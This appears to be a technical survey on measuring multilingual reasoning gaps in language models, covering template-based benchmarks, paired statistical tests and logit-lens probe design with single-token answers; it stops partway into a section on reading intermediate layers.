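A model may solve the German version of a problem but not the Swahili one, even when both are correct, natural and properly scored. It may misread Swahili, have had too little training in writing it, or need more tokens for the same text. It may also have seen the English original and its solution during training, which helps most in English and in languages where it easily recognises the problem.

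These causes affect hidden states in different ways. If the model misreads the problem, its hidden states reflect a different problem. If it recognises the English original, English may appear in its states because it is recalling a text, not because it reasons in English. A researcher therefore needs to know why the Swahili version is harder, as well as how much harder it is.

### Separating misreading from faulty reasoning

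*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* estimates how much of the gap comes from misunderstanding the question. The study tested open models that reason mostly in English, whatever language the question is in. To remove misunderstanding, the researchers kept the Swahili question but began the model's reasoning with "I understand the question as", followed by the benchmark's own English version. They also took the answer from the reasoning instead of the reply, to remove errors in wording the reply.

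Qwen3-4B's scores on the lowest level of PolyMath (125 problems, averaged over three runs, per cent correct) were as follows:

| | English | German | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 96.5 | 88.0 | 69.9 | 29.3 |
| Answer taken from the reasoning | 96.0 | 87.5 | 70.9 | 31.7 |
| English version supplied | 95.2 | 89.6 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| Both | 95.2 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

Because the two interventions may interact, the study averages the effect of supplying the English version with and without the other one:

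$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\right]$$

$S_0$ is the score without help, and the other subscripts mark scores with the understanding intervention ($U$), with the answer taken from the reasoning ($T$), and with both. For Swahili, this attributes (58.7 + 58.4)/2, or about 58.6 points, to misunderstanding, which is 87% of the 67.2-point gap to English. Wording the reply accounts for about 2 points, and the study attributes the remaining 6 or so to reasoning.

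By the same formula, misunderstanding explains only about a fifth of the German gap of 8.5 points. The remainder contains everything the interventions fail to fix, possibly including faulty items and misread number formats, so it doesn't prove that the model reasons worse about German questions. The Swahili result is much more robust. It also holds on the competition problems, where the English version raised the Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the English score of 53.9%.

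The intervention shows the models the English original, so some of the gain could come from recall. The models also reasoned in English, so the study doesn't measure how well they would have reasoned in Swahili after understanding the question.

### Templates that generate new problems

A template replaces the names and numbers in a problem with variables and computes the answer from them. "Ashley has \$20 and buys 3 tickets for \$4 each" becomes "[name] has \$[a] and buys [b] tickets for \$[c] each", with the answer $a - bc$ and the condition that $a$ exceeds $bc$. Setting $a$ = 50, $b$ = 7 and $c$ = 6 gives a problem with the answer 8 that the model has probably never seen. A translator translates the template once for each language, and the same numbers then produce parallel items in every language.

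*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) turns 248 of the 250 MGSM problems into templates, leaving out two that contain no digits. A Google model translated the templates, and native speakers corrected the translations. The set covers English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi, with five versions of each problem. Some versions change only the names, some change the numbers, and some add an irrelevant sentence.

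Changing the names made little difference to scores, but changing the numbers lowered them considerably. The table shows results for DeepSeek V3, which was prompted to reason in English. GPT-5.4 classified DeepSeek's errors on the versions with new numbers, and one answer could contain several kinds of error.

| DeepSeek V3 (%) | English | Chinese | Swahili | Igbo | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
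| Correct, original problems | 98.4 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 73.8 | 48.0 |
| Correct, new numbers | 92.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 64.6 | 38.0 |
| Misunderstood the language | 1.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 26.0 | 62.0 |
| Made an arithmetic error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Arithmetic errors were about equally common in all five languages, but misunderstandings rose steeply. This agrees with the PolyMath result, also for models that reason in English.

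*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) used fewer problems, more languages and a more thorough statistical analysis. It has 100 templates in 15 languages, ten of them European. Native speakers translated the templates with help from language models and replaced currencies, units and cultural references with local ones. Each template has 20 versions in each language, making 30,000 questions in total.

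The researchers ran 46 configurations of open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a given model solves a given question. The regression allows for differences between templates, languages and model families, so that a hard template or a strong family doesn't distort the other estimates. The coefficients are in log-odds, and the last column converts them into the effect on a model that would otherwise solve half the questions.

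| Change | Coefficient | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Model 3.6 times larger | +1.77 | 85% |
| 7.3 times as many web pages in the language | +0.77 | 68% |
| Extended reasoning phase switched on | +0.67 | 66% |
| Grammar one standard deviation further from English | −0.25 | 44% |

In these terms, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. The effect of web pages is also weaker in larger models, even after Enevoldsen and colleagues excluded models that scored above 90% in English and so had little room to improve. Using a larger model therefore narrows the gap between languages, but it does not reduce the disadvantage of a distant grammar.

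The evidence on whether high token counts hurt performance is inconclusive. A model that needs more tokens for a language than other models do is not clearly worse at it. But the languages that need many tokens are mostly those whose grammar is far from English (the correlation is 0.8), so the analysis can't separate the effect of token count from that of grammatical distance.

Enevoldsen and colleagues also looked for where solutions go wrong. They counted how many of the correct numbers from the question, the intermediate results and the final answer appeared in each response. The coefficient for web pages rose from 0.30 for the question to 0.42 for the intermediate results and 0.71 for the final answer, and they conclude that parsing the question isn't the only problem. This need not contradict the PolyMath result. A model can copy a 3 from the question without understanding "3 less than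 twice as many". Small errors also accumulate over several steps, so the final answer would show the widest gap even if errors were equally likely at every step. And these models received their instructions in the question's language, so many of them presumably wrote their steps in it too.

They also found that the difficulty of a template varied across languages with a standard deviation of 0.92 log-odds. Local details and remaining translation flaws may contribute to this variation. A problem that a model solves 80% of the time on average could easily have a solve rate of 61% in one language and 91% in another, so a researcher choosing problems can't rank them by difficulty in English and assume that the ranking holds in Hindi.

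Fresh versions should also show whether a model had learned the originals. If the English text had leaked, scores should fall most in English. Enevoldsen and colleagues instead found the smallest drop in English (1.7 points) and the largest in Russian (5.5), with an average of 3.1. The size of the drop was unrelated to how much text a language has. In MGSM-Pro the pattern depends on the model. With new numbers, GPT-4.1 lost 14.9 points in English and 10.4 in Twi, while DeepSeek V3 lost 5.7 and 10.0. New numbers can also be harder to calculate with. Gemini 2.5 Flash made arithmetic errors on 14.8% of the English questions, which would account for most of its drop there without any leakage.

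Two other benchmarks have similar aims. *Multilingual Reasoning via Self-training* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2025) introduced mGSM-Symbolic. According to Enevoldsen and colleagues, it is a static set of problems translated from the English GSM-Symbolic and, despite its name, has no templates. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) translated the templates for 94 kinds of puzzle, such as continuing a number sequence or finding a greatest common divisor. Researchers can set the difficulty and generate the same puzzles in all 14 languages.

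| Set | Languages | Content | Main drawback for internals work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM-Pro | 9, five of them African | 248 problems, five versions each | Researchers can't generate more versions, because the templates and code are not public |
| Multilingual GSM-Symbolic | 15 | 100 templates, any number of versions | No verified Swahili, Thai, Bengali or Telugu; local details differ between languages |
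| mGSM-Symbolic | 11 | Fixed translated problems | No fresh versions |
| Multilingual Reasoning Gym | 14 | 94 tasks, any number of versions | Some tasks contain hardly any language; six use English words or sentences; no native speaker checked Swahili, Bengali or Telugu |

Templates need the same checks as ordinary translations. On MGSM-Pro questions with new numbers, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored higher in Swahili (93.0%) than in French (88.6%), the same unexpected order that revealed the faults in MGSM.

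### When difficulty looks like a different mechanism

Suppose the logit lens shows many English words in the middle layers for German problems but few for Swahili ones. The model may process Swahili along a separate pathway, or it may have failed to understand the Swahili questions and so formed no clear concept that the lens could display as an English word.

Misreading a problem leaves traces in a model's hidden states. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* labelled a problem as misread if the model failed it without the English version but solved it with that version supplied. A small classifier trained on Qwen3-4B's final-layer state at the end of the reasoning then distinguished misread from understood problems with 85.5% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two groups), compared with 66.2% for guessing from each language's overall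 rate of misreading. A comparison of German and Swahili states could therefore be detecting only the difference between misread and understood problems.

Some measures of internal reasoning contain accuracy in their definition. One is the latent reasoning score of Liu and colleagues, which credits correct answers that come before the written steps contain them:

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

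Here $a(r)$ is the accuracy when the model sees a share $r$ of the steps, and $g(r)$ is the proportion of correct answers that already appear in those steps. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili on MGSM, but this gap reflects lower accuracy in Swahili, where the area under $a(r)$ is 0.38, compared with 0.75 in English. Dividing each score by this area gives 71% for English and 79% for Swahili. So when the model was right, it was at least as likely in Swahili as in English to be right before the answer had appeared in its steps. The lower score fairly measures how much the model can solve this way, but it is not evidence that the model solves Swahili problems differently.

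Dividing by accuracy can also mislead, because it limits the comparison to correct answers, which come from different problems in each language. In an invented example, 125 of 250 problems are short and 125 are long. In both languages, the English signal (say, the average probability of English tokens in the middle layers) is 0.10 on short problems and 0.30 on long ones.

| | Short problems solved | Long problems solved | Average signal on solved problems |
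|---|---|---|---|
| German | 120 | 100 | 0.19 |
| Swahili | 80 | 20 | 0.14 |

The model processes each kind of problem the same way in both languages, but its solved Swahili problems look less English because keeping only solved items selects easier problems in the weaker language. The bias could also go the other way. If the model solves Swahili questions mainly when they contain names and loanwords familiar from English, the solved items will have more English in their text than the rest.

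### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is to keep only the problems that the model solves in both languages. If the 100 problems solved in Swahili in the example were all solved in German too, both averages become 0.14 and the false difference disappears. But the result then holds only for the easier problems. Four in five of the remaining problems are short, compared with half of the original set, so the comparison could miss a model that uses English only for long calculations.

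Researchers could also match accuracy across languages. Dobler and colleagues report that, at the same setting, Qwen3-8B solved 45.7% of their puzzles in English and 32.3% in Swahili. Making the Swahili puzzles easier could equalize the scores, but the two sets would then contain different problems. If the English signal depends on the length of the calculation, as in the example, the adjustment would itself create a difference in that signal.

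Making the stronger language harder is a more useful control. A researcher could add irrelevant sentences to German problems, or use larger numbers, until the model fails as often as it does in Swahili. If the English signal in German then falls to the Swahili level, difficulty alone could explain the original contrast. If it stays high, failure in general doesn't explain the contrast, but failure to understand the language still could, since larger numbers don't make German harder to read.

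The most informative option is to report solved and unsolved problems separately. Parallel items fall into four groups: solved in both languages, only in German, only in Swahili, and in neither. If the Swahili signal is weak only on unsolved problems, this suggests that the weakness reflects failure to solve them, whereas a signal that is also weak on problems solved in both languages is better evidence of a different pathway.

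The misreading test can further divide the unsolved problems into those the model solves when given the English version and those it still fails. Researchers should use the test only to sort problems, and must record the hidden states in separate runs without the English text, because that text would itself produce the signal they are studying.

Templates make these groups more reliable, because a single answer may be right by luck or wrong by a slip. Solving four of five versions in one language and one of five in another is a clearer contrast than one right and one wrong answer. Researchers can also compare a solved and a failed version of the same Swahili template. The wording is the same in both, so it can't explain a difference in the model's states, though the numbers may.

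### Sample size and paired tests

With 250 items, one item is worth 0.4 percentage points. For a score $p$ on $n$ items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is 3.7 points either way at 90% accuracy and 6.2 points at 50%. Selecting a subset of the items widens it. With 100 items, the margin at 50% accuracy is 9.8 points.

These margins treat each language's score as if it came from its own random set of problems. Parallel items allow a better comparison. Take a model with these invented results on 250 items:

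| | German right | German wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English right | 209 | 16 |
| English wrong | 4 | 21 |

The model scores 90.0% in English and 85.2% in German on the same 250 problems. On 230 of them the outcome was the same in both languages, so they don't show which language is harder. McNemar's test uses only the other 20, of which the model solved 16 only in English and 4 only in German. If the languages were equally hard, each of these 20 would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.2% of the time. The paired difference is 4.8 points with a margin of 3.5, which puts the English advantage between 1.3 and 8.3 points. Treating the two scores as independent would widen the margin to 5.8 points, and the interval would then include zero.

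The paired test is more sensitive here because it removes the variation that comes from some problems being hard in every language. Internal measures can be paired too, by subtracting the German signal from the Swahili signal for each problem and testing whether the average difference is zero. A study that compares ten languages with English also needs a stricter significance threshold. At the usual 5%, ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. If the threshold were divided by ten, the result above would no longer be significant.

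Several versions of one problem don't count as several problems. Xu and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language, on 1,240 pairs per language (248 problems with five versions each). English was significantly better for Swahili, Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba. In Swahili, for example, DeepSeek V3 scored 86.3% with English reasoning and 82.7% with Swahili reasoning. The test assumes independent pairs, however, and versions of one problem tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between versions were 0.5, the 1,240 pairs would be worth only

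$$\frac{1240}{1 + (5-1)\times 0.5} \approx 413$$

independent ones, and some of the smaller differences might no longer be significant.

Enevoldsen and colleagues measured this effect in their data. The standard error of a score was 2.3 points with 20 versions of each of 100 templates, but would be at most 1.1 with 2,000 independent questions per language. Going from 5 to 10 versions per template reduced the error by only 6%, while halving it would take about 400 templates. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore add problems before adding versions, and average the versions of each problem before running a paired test.

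## Designing probe tasks with single-token answers

Even a large and well-matched set of arithmetic problems can't show which language a model works in, because the answers are numerals. Researchers need answers in words to identify the language, and the logit lens limits which words they can use.

The lens gives probabilities for the next token only. If a model is about to answer 花 (flower), and both 花 and "flower" are single tokens, a researcher can compare their probabilities at every layer. If the answer has several tokens, the lens covers only the first, which can be ambiguous. For example, a tokenizer might split the Russian цветок (flower) into цвет and ок. Because цвет is also the Russian word for "colour", a high probability for it could indicate either word. To see the second token, the researcher has to add цвет to the prompt and run the model again, so the prompt then contains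 the beginning of a Russian answer.

The prompt must also make the answer obvious, which rules out open-ended sentences. Words that German and English share, such as "Wind", are unsuitable because the answer must belong to only one language.

### Prompts and word lists for Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt that meet these conditions. The translation prompts give four solved examples and then a fifth word to translate. With German as the source language, one looks like this:

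```
Deutsch: "Tugend" - 中文: "德"
Deutsch: "Sitz" - 中文: "座"
Deutsch: "Schnee" - 中文: "雪"
Deutsch: "Berg" - 中文: "山"
Deutsch: "Blume" - 中文: "
```

The words mean virtue, seat, snow, mountain and flower, and 中文 means "Chinese". The last line stops after an opening quotation mark, so the only sensible continuation is 花. The prompt contains no English. The examples also make an instruction unnecessary. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* that an instruction could introduce another language.

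The repetition prompts have the same layout but use Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy the last word. They serve as a comparison because the model can copy a word without using its meaning. The cloze prompts give two solved examples, then a sentence with a gap. The sentence for "flower" describes a common gift that grows in gardens.

Wendler and colleagues chose the words in four steps:

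1. They scanned Llama 2's 32,000 vocabulary entries for Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation. This gave 139 words.
2. They used the translation service DeepL to put the English words into German, French and Russian. They translated each word together with its cloze sentence, so that the context would settle ambiguous cases.
3. They discarded words that begin with the same token as their English equivalent. For example, "photograph" and the French "photographier" both begin with "photo", so that token would not reveal the language.
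4. They discarded words for which DeepL had used a different translation in the cloze sentence.

| Answer language | Words kept | Single tokens in Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 |
| German | 104 | 45 |
| French | 56 | 31 |
| Russian | 115 | 15 |
| Estonian (a smaller extra test) | 99 | 1 |

Only the Chinese list consists entirely of single-token words. The French list is the shortest of the first four, probably because French and English share much vocabulary. Its remaining words look the least like English, so results for them may not hold for French in general.

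The main Chinese translation test has 353 prompts, but their answers come from a list of only 139 words. The prompts start from German (120), French (118) or Russian (115), and all three sets use the same list, so most words are the answer to two or three prompts. If the three versions of an item always gave similar results, the correct error bars would be up to about 1.7 times as wide as those for 353 independent prompts.

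The counts also suggest that step 3 applied only to answers. Only 56 French words remained as answers, but 118 were used as source words for Chinese. Some of those 118 presumably begin like their English translations. If the model briefly favours copying the French source word, that word's first token could count as English. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) handles a similar problem by sorting candidate answers by whether they share all, some or none of their tokens with the source word. Researchers can sort the English equivalents the same way. If English appears only when the English equivalent shares tokens with the source word, copying is the more likely explanation.

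### Adding up the possible first tokens

Most of the German and Russian answers take several tokens, and even a single-token word can begin in more than one way. A model could write "flower" as one token or start with "fl" and continue from there. Wendler and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word:

$$P(\text{language} = \ell) = \sum_{t \in \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P(x_{n+1} = t)$$

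Here $w_\ell$ is the answer in language $\ell$, $x_{n+1}$ is the next token, and $\text{Start}(w_\ell)$ contains every vocabulary entry that is a prefix of the word, with or without a leading space. For Chinese and Russian it also contains the first byte of the word, because Llama 2 can write a character missing from its vocabulary as a series of bytes. For example, UTF-8 encodes 花 as the three bytes E8, 8A and B1.

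The probabilities for different languages need not add up to 1, because the model also assigns probability to other words. The probabilities in the following example are invented, and each row for an English token combines the versions with and without a leading space.

| Token | Layer 14 | Layer 20 | Other words that it can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 0.00 | 0.30 | flowerpot |
| flow | 0.00 | 0.04 | flow, flowing |
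| fl | 0.02 | 0.03 | flag, floor, French "fleur" |
| f | 0.06 | 0.05 | fire, fish, French "feu" |
| **English total** | **0.08** | **0.42** | |
| 花 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 花生 (peanut) |
| First byte of 花 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Thousands of other characters |
| **Chinese total** | **0.01** | **0.07** | |

At layer 20, most of the English total comes from "flower" itself. At layer 14, the total is 0.08 although "flower" has no probability, so the model could be about to write "fire", "feu" or a word beginning with f in some other language.

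This error grows if the researcher converts the totals into shares. Bayazit and colleagues plot the raw sums, but to measure how strongly one language dominates, they divide each language's sum by the total over all candidate languages. With only English and Chinese as candidates, layer 14 would score 0.08/0.09, or 89% English, because of a few stray letters. Researchers can guard against this by calculating shares only for layers where the raw total is well above zero.

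Short prefixes are harmless when probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary, as it nearly is in Llama 2's early layers, because ten tokens out of 32,000 would have a combined probability of about 0.0003. Short prefixes matter in layers where the model assigns higher probability to certain tokens but not yet to a particular word.

### A matched-word control

A researcher can estimate the stray probability by calculating the same sum for a word that has nothing to do with the prompt. The control word should begin with the same letters as the answer, have a similar length and frequency, and be a single token if the answer is one. For "flower", "flag" would do. Suppose that the token "flag" has a probability of zero at both layers. Its total then consists only of "f" and "fl":

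| | Layer 14 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| "flag" | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| **Difference** | **0.00** | **0.34** |

The apparent English signal at layer 14 disappears, but most of the signal at layer 20 remains. The control doesn't remove the 0.04 for "flow" because "flag" doesn't start with "flow". The Chinese answer, 花, also needs a control, such as 路 (road), which starts with the same byte. This second control reduces the Chinese total at layer 20 from 0.07 to 0.06.

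Another kind of control word tests whether the English signal is specific to the answer. In the prompt above, "mountain" and "snow" are the English words for two of the solved examples. If they score as high as the answer, "flower", in the middle layers, the lens is picking up English words related to the prompt rather than the answer itself. The researcher should choose all control words before looking at the results and subtract the control word's score from the answer's score for each item, which allows a paired test.

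Stricter word selection can prevent some of the problem. Dumas and colleagues compare only sets of starting tokens that don't overlap. If single letters count as starting tokens, this rules out every pair of words with the same first letter, including "flower" and "fleur". Bayazit and colleagues instead keep pairs that share a beginning and count a shared token such as "photo" fully for both languages, which brings the two languages' shares closer together. This is acceptable for comparing models on the same items, but shared spelling then makes English and French look more alike than English and Chinese.

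### What the constraint costs

The biggest drawback of single-token answers is that they limit which words researchers can test. A word gets its own vocabulary entry because it is frequent in the tokenizer's training text, so words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English are nearly always short and common. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only very simple concepts, and none that is specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods). A result for "flower" and "mountain" may not hold for "although" or "per cent". It also provides little evidence about relations such as "twice as many", which matter most in a reasoning problem.

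Schut and colleagues raise the related objection that in a single-token task, nearly all the probability should end up on one correct token, whereas ordinary writing allows many continuations at each step. They suggest this may be one reason their conclusions differ from those of Wendler and colleagues.

The constraint also favours languages that the tokenizer handles well. If English probability varies between words with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 139 Chinese words has a standard error of 0.025. With only 15 single-token Russian words, the standard error is 0.077, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance. A study that needs the same concepts as single tokens in Chinese, German, French and Russian could use at most 15 concepts, or at most one if it included Estonian.

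Including multi-token words restores the number of test words but creates another difference between the languages. Every Chinese answer is then a single token, while 87% of the Russian answers are longer. Wendler and colleagues suspect that having suitable tokens reduces the detour through English. Their German list, which has 45 single-token words and 59 multi-token words, could be used to check this. If the two groups differ as much as Chinese and Russian do, tokenization could explain the contrast between those languages.

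#### Byte tokens

*The African Language Tax* (2026) explains that tokenizers fall back on very short pieces, sometimes single bytes, for scripts that their vocabulary barely covers. A first byte is very weak evidence of which word the model is writing. In Unicode text, the byte E8 begins 4,096 Chinese characters, many of which are also used in Japanese. Every letter in Hindi, Bengali, Telugu and Thai begins with the same byte, E0. If a model writes these languages in bytes, the first token of an answer can't even distinguish their scripts, let alone identify a word.

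Bytes matter little for 花 because Llama 2's vocabulary includes it, and the tokenizer uses bytes only for characters missing from the vocabulary. The researcher should leave out answers that begin with a byte or score the whole word.

#### Missing synonyms

Each list contains one translation per word. If the list has "flower" but the model assigns probability to "blossom", that probability isn't counted for any language. This makes the scores too low, by amounts that vary between languages. The effect may be large when a model is weak. In the Estonian cloze test, Llama 2 7B never gave the expected answer, and Wendler and colleagues suggest that accepting synonyms, or having human experts write the sentences, might have improved the result.

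#### Translated cloze sentences

GPT-4 wrote the cloze sentences in English and DeepL translated them, so the translations may retain English wording. A translated sentence can also give away part of the answer. In German, the article before the gap must match the missing noun. "Eine" fits "Blume" (flower) but not "Ball", while the English "a" fits both. A Chinese translation might contain 朵, a counting word for flowers and clouds. Such hints favour a particular word in the answer language and are absent from the English version. A researcher can avoid them by having native speakers write the sentences so that nothing before the gap depends on the noun's grammar.

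Translation and repetition prompts avoid these problems because they contain no sentences. But they name the concept, whereas the model must infer the missing word in a cloze sentence. The cloze task is therefore the closest of the three to reasoning, although it still takes only one step.

### Accepting synonyms

Dumas and colleagues replaced the single translations with sets of words from BabelNet, a large multilingual dictionary. For the concept of a shop, the French set includes "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce". They then added up the probabilities of all tokens that can begin any of these words, counting each token once.

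Counting several translations recovers probability that a single translation would miss, but it can make a token's language ambiguous. The French words "boutique" and "commerce" are also English words. If the English set contains only "shop" and "store", the two sets share no tokens and pass the overlap rule, yet a decoded "commerce" would count as French when it could equally be English. Researchers should therefore check each token against a full dictionary of the other language, not only against the words they track.

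Larger sets of answer words collect more stray probability. If the dictionary lists six English words for a concept and two Chinese ones, English has an advantage even if the model favors neither language. Researchers can correct for this by using the English set for an unrelated concept, with about the same number of starting tokens, as a control.

In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the same word set in 13 languages to three models (the multilingual Aya-23 8B, the mainly English Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese). They added a probability threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. This removes scattered probability on short prefixes, but it can also hide a weak signal, such as a probability of 0.04 on each of two synonyms in a language. Subtracting a control keeps such signals.

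Overlaps are harder to avoid with 13 languages. For example, Trinley and colleagues include 心脏, the Chinese word for "heart", among their sample words, and the Japanese word is 心臓. If a tokenizer gives each character its own token, both words start with the token 心, and the lens can't be used to distinguish them. Overlap depends on the tokenizer, so researchers have to repeat the check for every model.

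### Scoring the whole word

Japanese and Chinese share so many characters that Zhong and colleagues abandoned first-token scores. Single characters are also often ambiguous, so they used longer words, mostly of two characters. They took word pairs that differ between Japanese and Chinese from a database that compares the two vocabularies, had GPT-4 translate them into English and French, and checked the translations. This gave 166 items.

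To score a word at layer $j$, they apply the lens to get the probability of its first token, add that token to the prompt, apply the lens again at the same layer for the second token, and so on. The score is the product:

$$P^{(j)}(w) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P^{(j)}(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

One of their items is "principle", which is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese, so only the second character differs. Suppose the model assigns 原 a probability of 0.40 and, once 原 is in the prompt, assigns 0.70 to 則 and 0.20 to 则. The first-token score would be 0.40 for both languages, but the whole-word scores would be 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 for Japanese and 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 for Chinese.

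Scoring a word by multiplying its token probabilities tends to give words with more tokens lower scores, because each probability is below 1. A three-token word with a probability of 0.6 at each step scores 0.22, while a single-token word with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5. This favours English, whose words usually need fewer tokens. Researchers can limit the effect by comparing words with the same number of tokens.

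The other weakness is more serious for a study of latent English. To score a two-token English word, the researcher must put its first token into the prompt. The model then continues an answer already begun in English, so English is no longer latent at that position. Only the first factor measures what the model favoured without help. The later factors help distinguish words that begin the same way, such as 原則 and 原则, but researchers should report the first factor separately.

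### Decoding words that have no token of their own

The logit lens compares a hidden state with one vector per vocabulary entry. A word like "unhappiness", which Llama 2 splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", has no vector of its own, so the lens cannot show it, even if the model represents it as a single unit.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the hidden state at the last token of a multi-token English word represents the whole word. They inserted that state in place of the word in a new prompt that asks the model to repeat the word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2 7B, the model reproduced the whole word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with states from every layer.

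Kaplan and colleagues used this decoder on the word the model had just read, whereas a test for latent English would use it on the word the model is about to write. The instruction to repeat a word is in English, which could make the model name a concept in English whatever language the state came from. To check for this, a researcher could run the decoder with instructions in English and in Chinese. If the decoded word changes language with the instruction, the state contains the concept but the test hasn't identified its language. A failure to decode means little, because the decoder failed on more than a fifth of the words even though they were in the text.

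Kaplan and colleagues artificially split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the state at the last piece with the model's input token vectors. At layer 15, the closest vector belonged to the original word more than 80% of the time. Because the correct token is known in advance, the same test could help calibrate decoding methods by showing how often they miss a word that the model has recognised.

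### Doing without a fixed answer

Some methods don't require a known answer. For example, Bayazit and colleagues ran a language classifier on short continuations from intermediate layers. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) also extends the lens to decode multi-token answers. *LinguaMap* (2026) rebuilds whole words from the decoded pieces before running a language identifier on them, because a single piece often fits several languages.

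These methods work on ordinary text in any language the classifier can identify. But a language label doesn't show whether the decoded text is related to the answer, so an English fragment about the weather would count as much as the word "flower".

To match words by meaning, Schut and colleagues let the model write a sentence, then check whether each word's English equivalent appears among the tokens decoded at earlier layers. They separately report how many matches are words spelled the same in both languages. But searching many layers makes chance matches more likely. If an unrelated English word had a 1% chance of appearing at each of 80 layers, and the layers were independent, it would appear at least once in 55% of cases. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers are similar, and searching for matched control words would measure it.

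Qian and Scherrer instead add up probability over groups of tokens: all tokens in a script, characters that only one of two related languages uses, or English function words such as "the". When the model they studied was translating into Norwegian, tokens in the Latin alphabet already had about half of the probability in the first 15 layers, before any sign of the output language appeared. With groups this large, only a change from the starting level is informative.

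| Method | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One token per language (Wendler and colleagues, Chinese) | Short, common words | Very few words in most languages |
| Sum over first tokens (Wendler and colleagues; Bayazit and colleagues) | Any known answer | Short prefixes and bytes also fit other words |
| Synonym sets (Dumas and colleagues; Trinley and colleagues) | Concepts with several names | Bigger sets collect more stray probability |
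| Product over the whole word (Zhong and colleagues) | Words that begin alike | Long words score lower, and later tokens depend on a supplied beginning |
| Prompt to repeat the word (Kaplan and colleagues) | Multi-token words | Misses many words, and the instruction may set the language |
| Language identifier (Bayazit and colleagues; *LinguaMap*) | Open text | Ignores whether the meaning is right |
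| Search for the English equivalent (Schut and colleagues) | Open text | Many layers give many chances of a match |
| Sum over a script or word class (Qian and Scherrer) | Open text | High starting level, no link to the answer |

For most word tasks, first-token sums over synonym sets, minus a matched control, are the best starting point. They need only one run per prompt and add nothing to the answer. Whole-word scores are worth adding when the compared languages share a script and many of their words begin alike. If there are enough true single-token items, researchers should report them separately to show whether the result depends on the summing method.

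### Larger vocabularies

Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 entries is small compared with Llama 3's 128,256 and Gemma 2's 256,000, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). Larger vocabularies contain more single-token words, at least in English. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested the same large set of English words on several tokenizers and found about 7,500 single-token words for models of the GPT-2 family and about 28,000 for Gemma 2 2B. With a list of that size, a researcher could match words for frequency and include verbs and abstract nouns.

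Other languages have gained unevenly. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) measures how many tokens current tokenizers need per word, or per character in scripts without spaces between words. OpenAI's gpt-oss models average 1.3 tokens per word in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German. Czech and Polish need between 2.2 and 3.7, depending on the tokenizer. Nouns probably need more tokens than these averages, because ordinary text is full of short function words that take one token each.

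Tokenization has improved most clearly for Chinese and Thai. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, uses 0.67 tokens per Chinese character, so many two-character Chinese words must now be single tokens. These words are less ambiguous than single characters. Gemma 3 uses 0.37 tokens per Thai character, or nearly three characters per token. A Thai word list, which would have been unworkable with Llama 2, may now be feasible.

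Researchers can't reuse the old lists for a new model. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), only 9,651 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens also occur in Llama 3's vocabulary. That count may understate the real overlap, since tokenizers differ in how they mark a leading space, but it is low enough that researchers have to scan each model's vocabulary separately.

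Longer tokens can also distort a comparison between models. In a vocabulary with one token per character, 花朵, another Chinese word for "flower", begins with the token 花, so its probability counts towards the Chinese total. If a newer model has 花朵 as a single token, that token is not a prefix of 花 and is left out of the total. The newer model would then seem to give Chinese less probability in its middle layers only because its vocabulary contains the longer word. Adding such words as synonyms solves this, and a comparison of several models should include an analysis of the words that are single tokens in all of them.

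A tokenizer may split a word differently after a quotation mark than on its own, so the researcher should tokenize each answer inside the full prompt. Chat models often add formatting tokens after the user's text. Bayazit and colleagues take the hidden state at the end of the task, before those tokens, so that they read the same position in chat models as in base models.

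## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens on word tasks

With a suitable word list, a researcher can track the English and Chinese versions of an answer through a model's layers and see which appears first. Wendler and colleagues did this in all three sizes of Llama 2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively. They applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt at every layer, then averaged the probabilities over the prompts.

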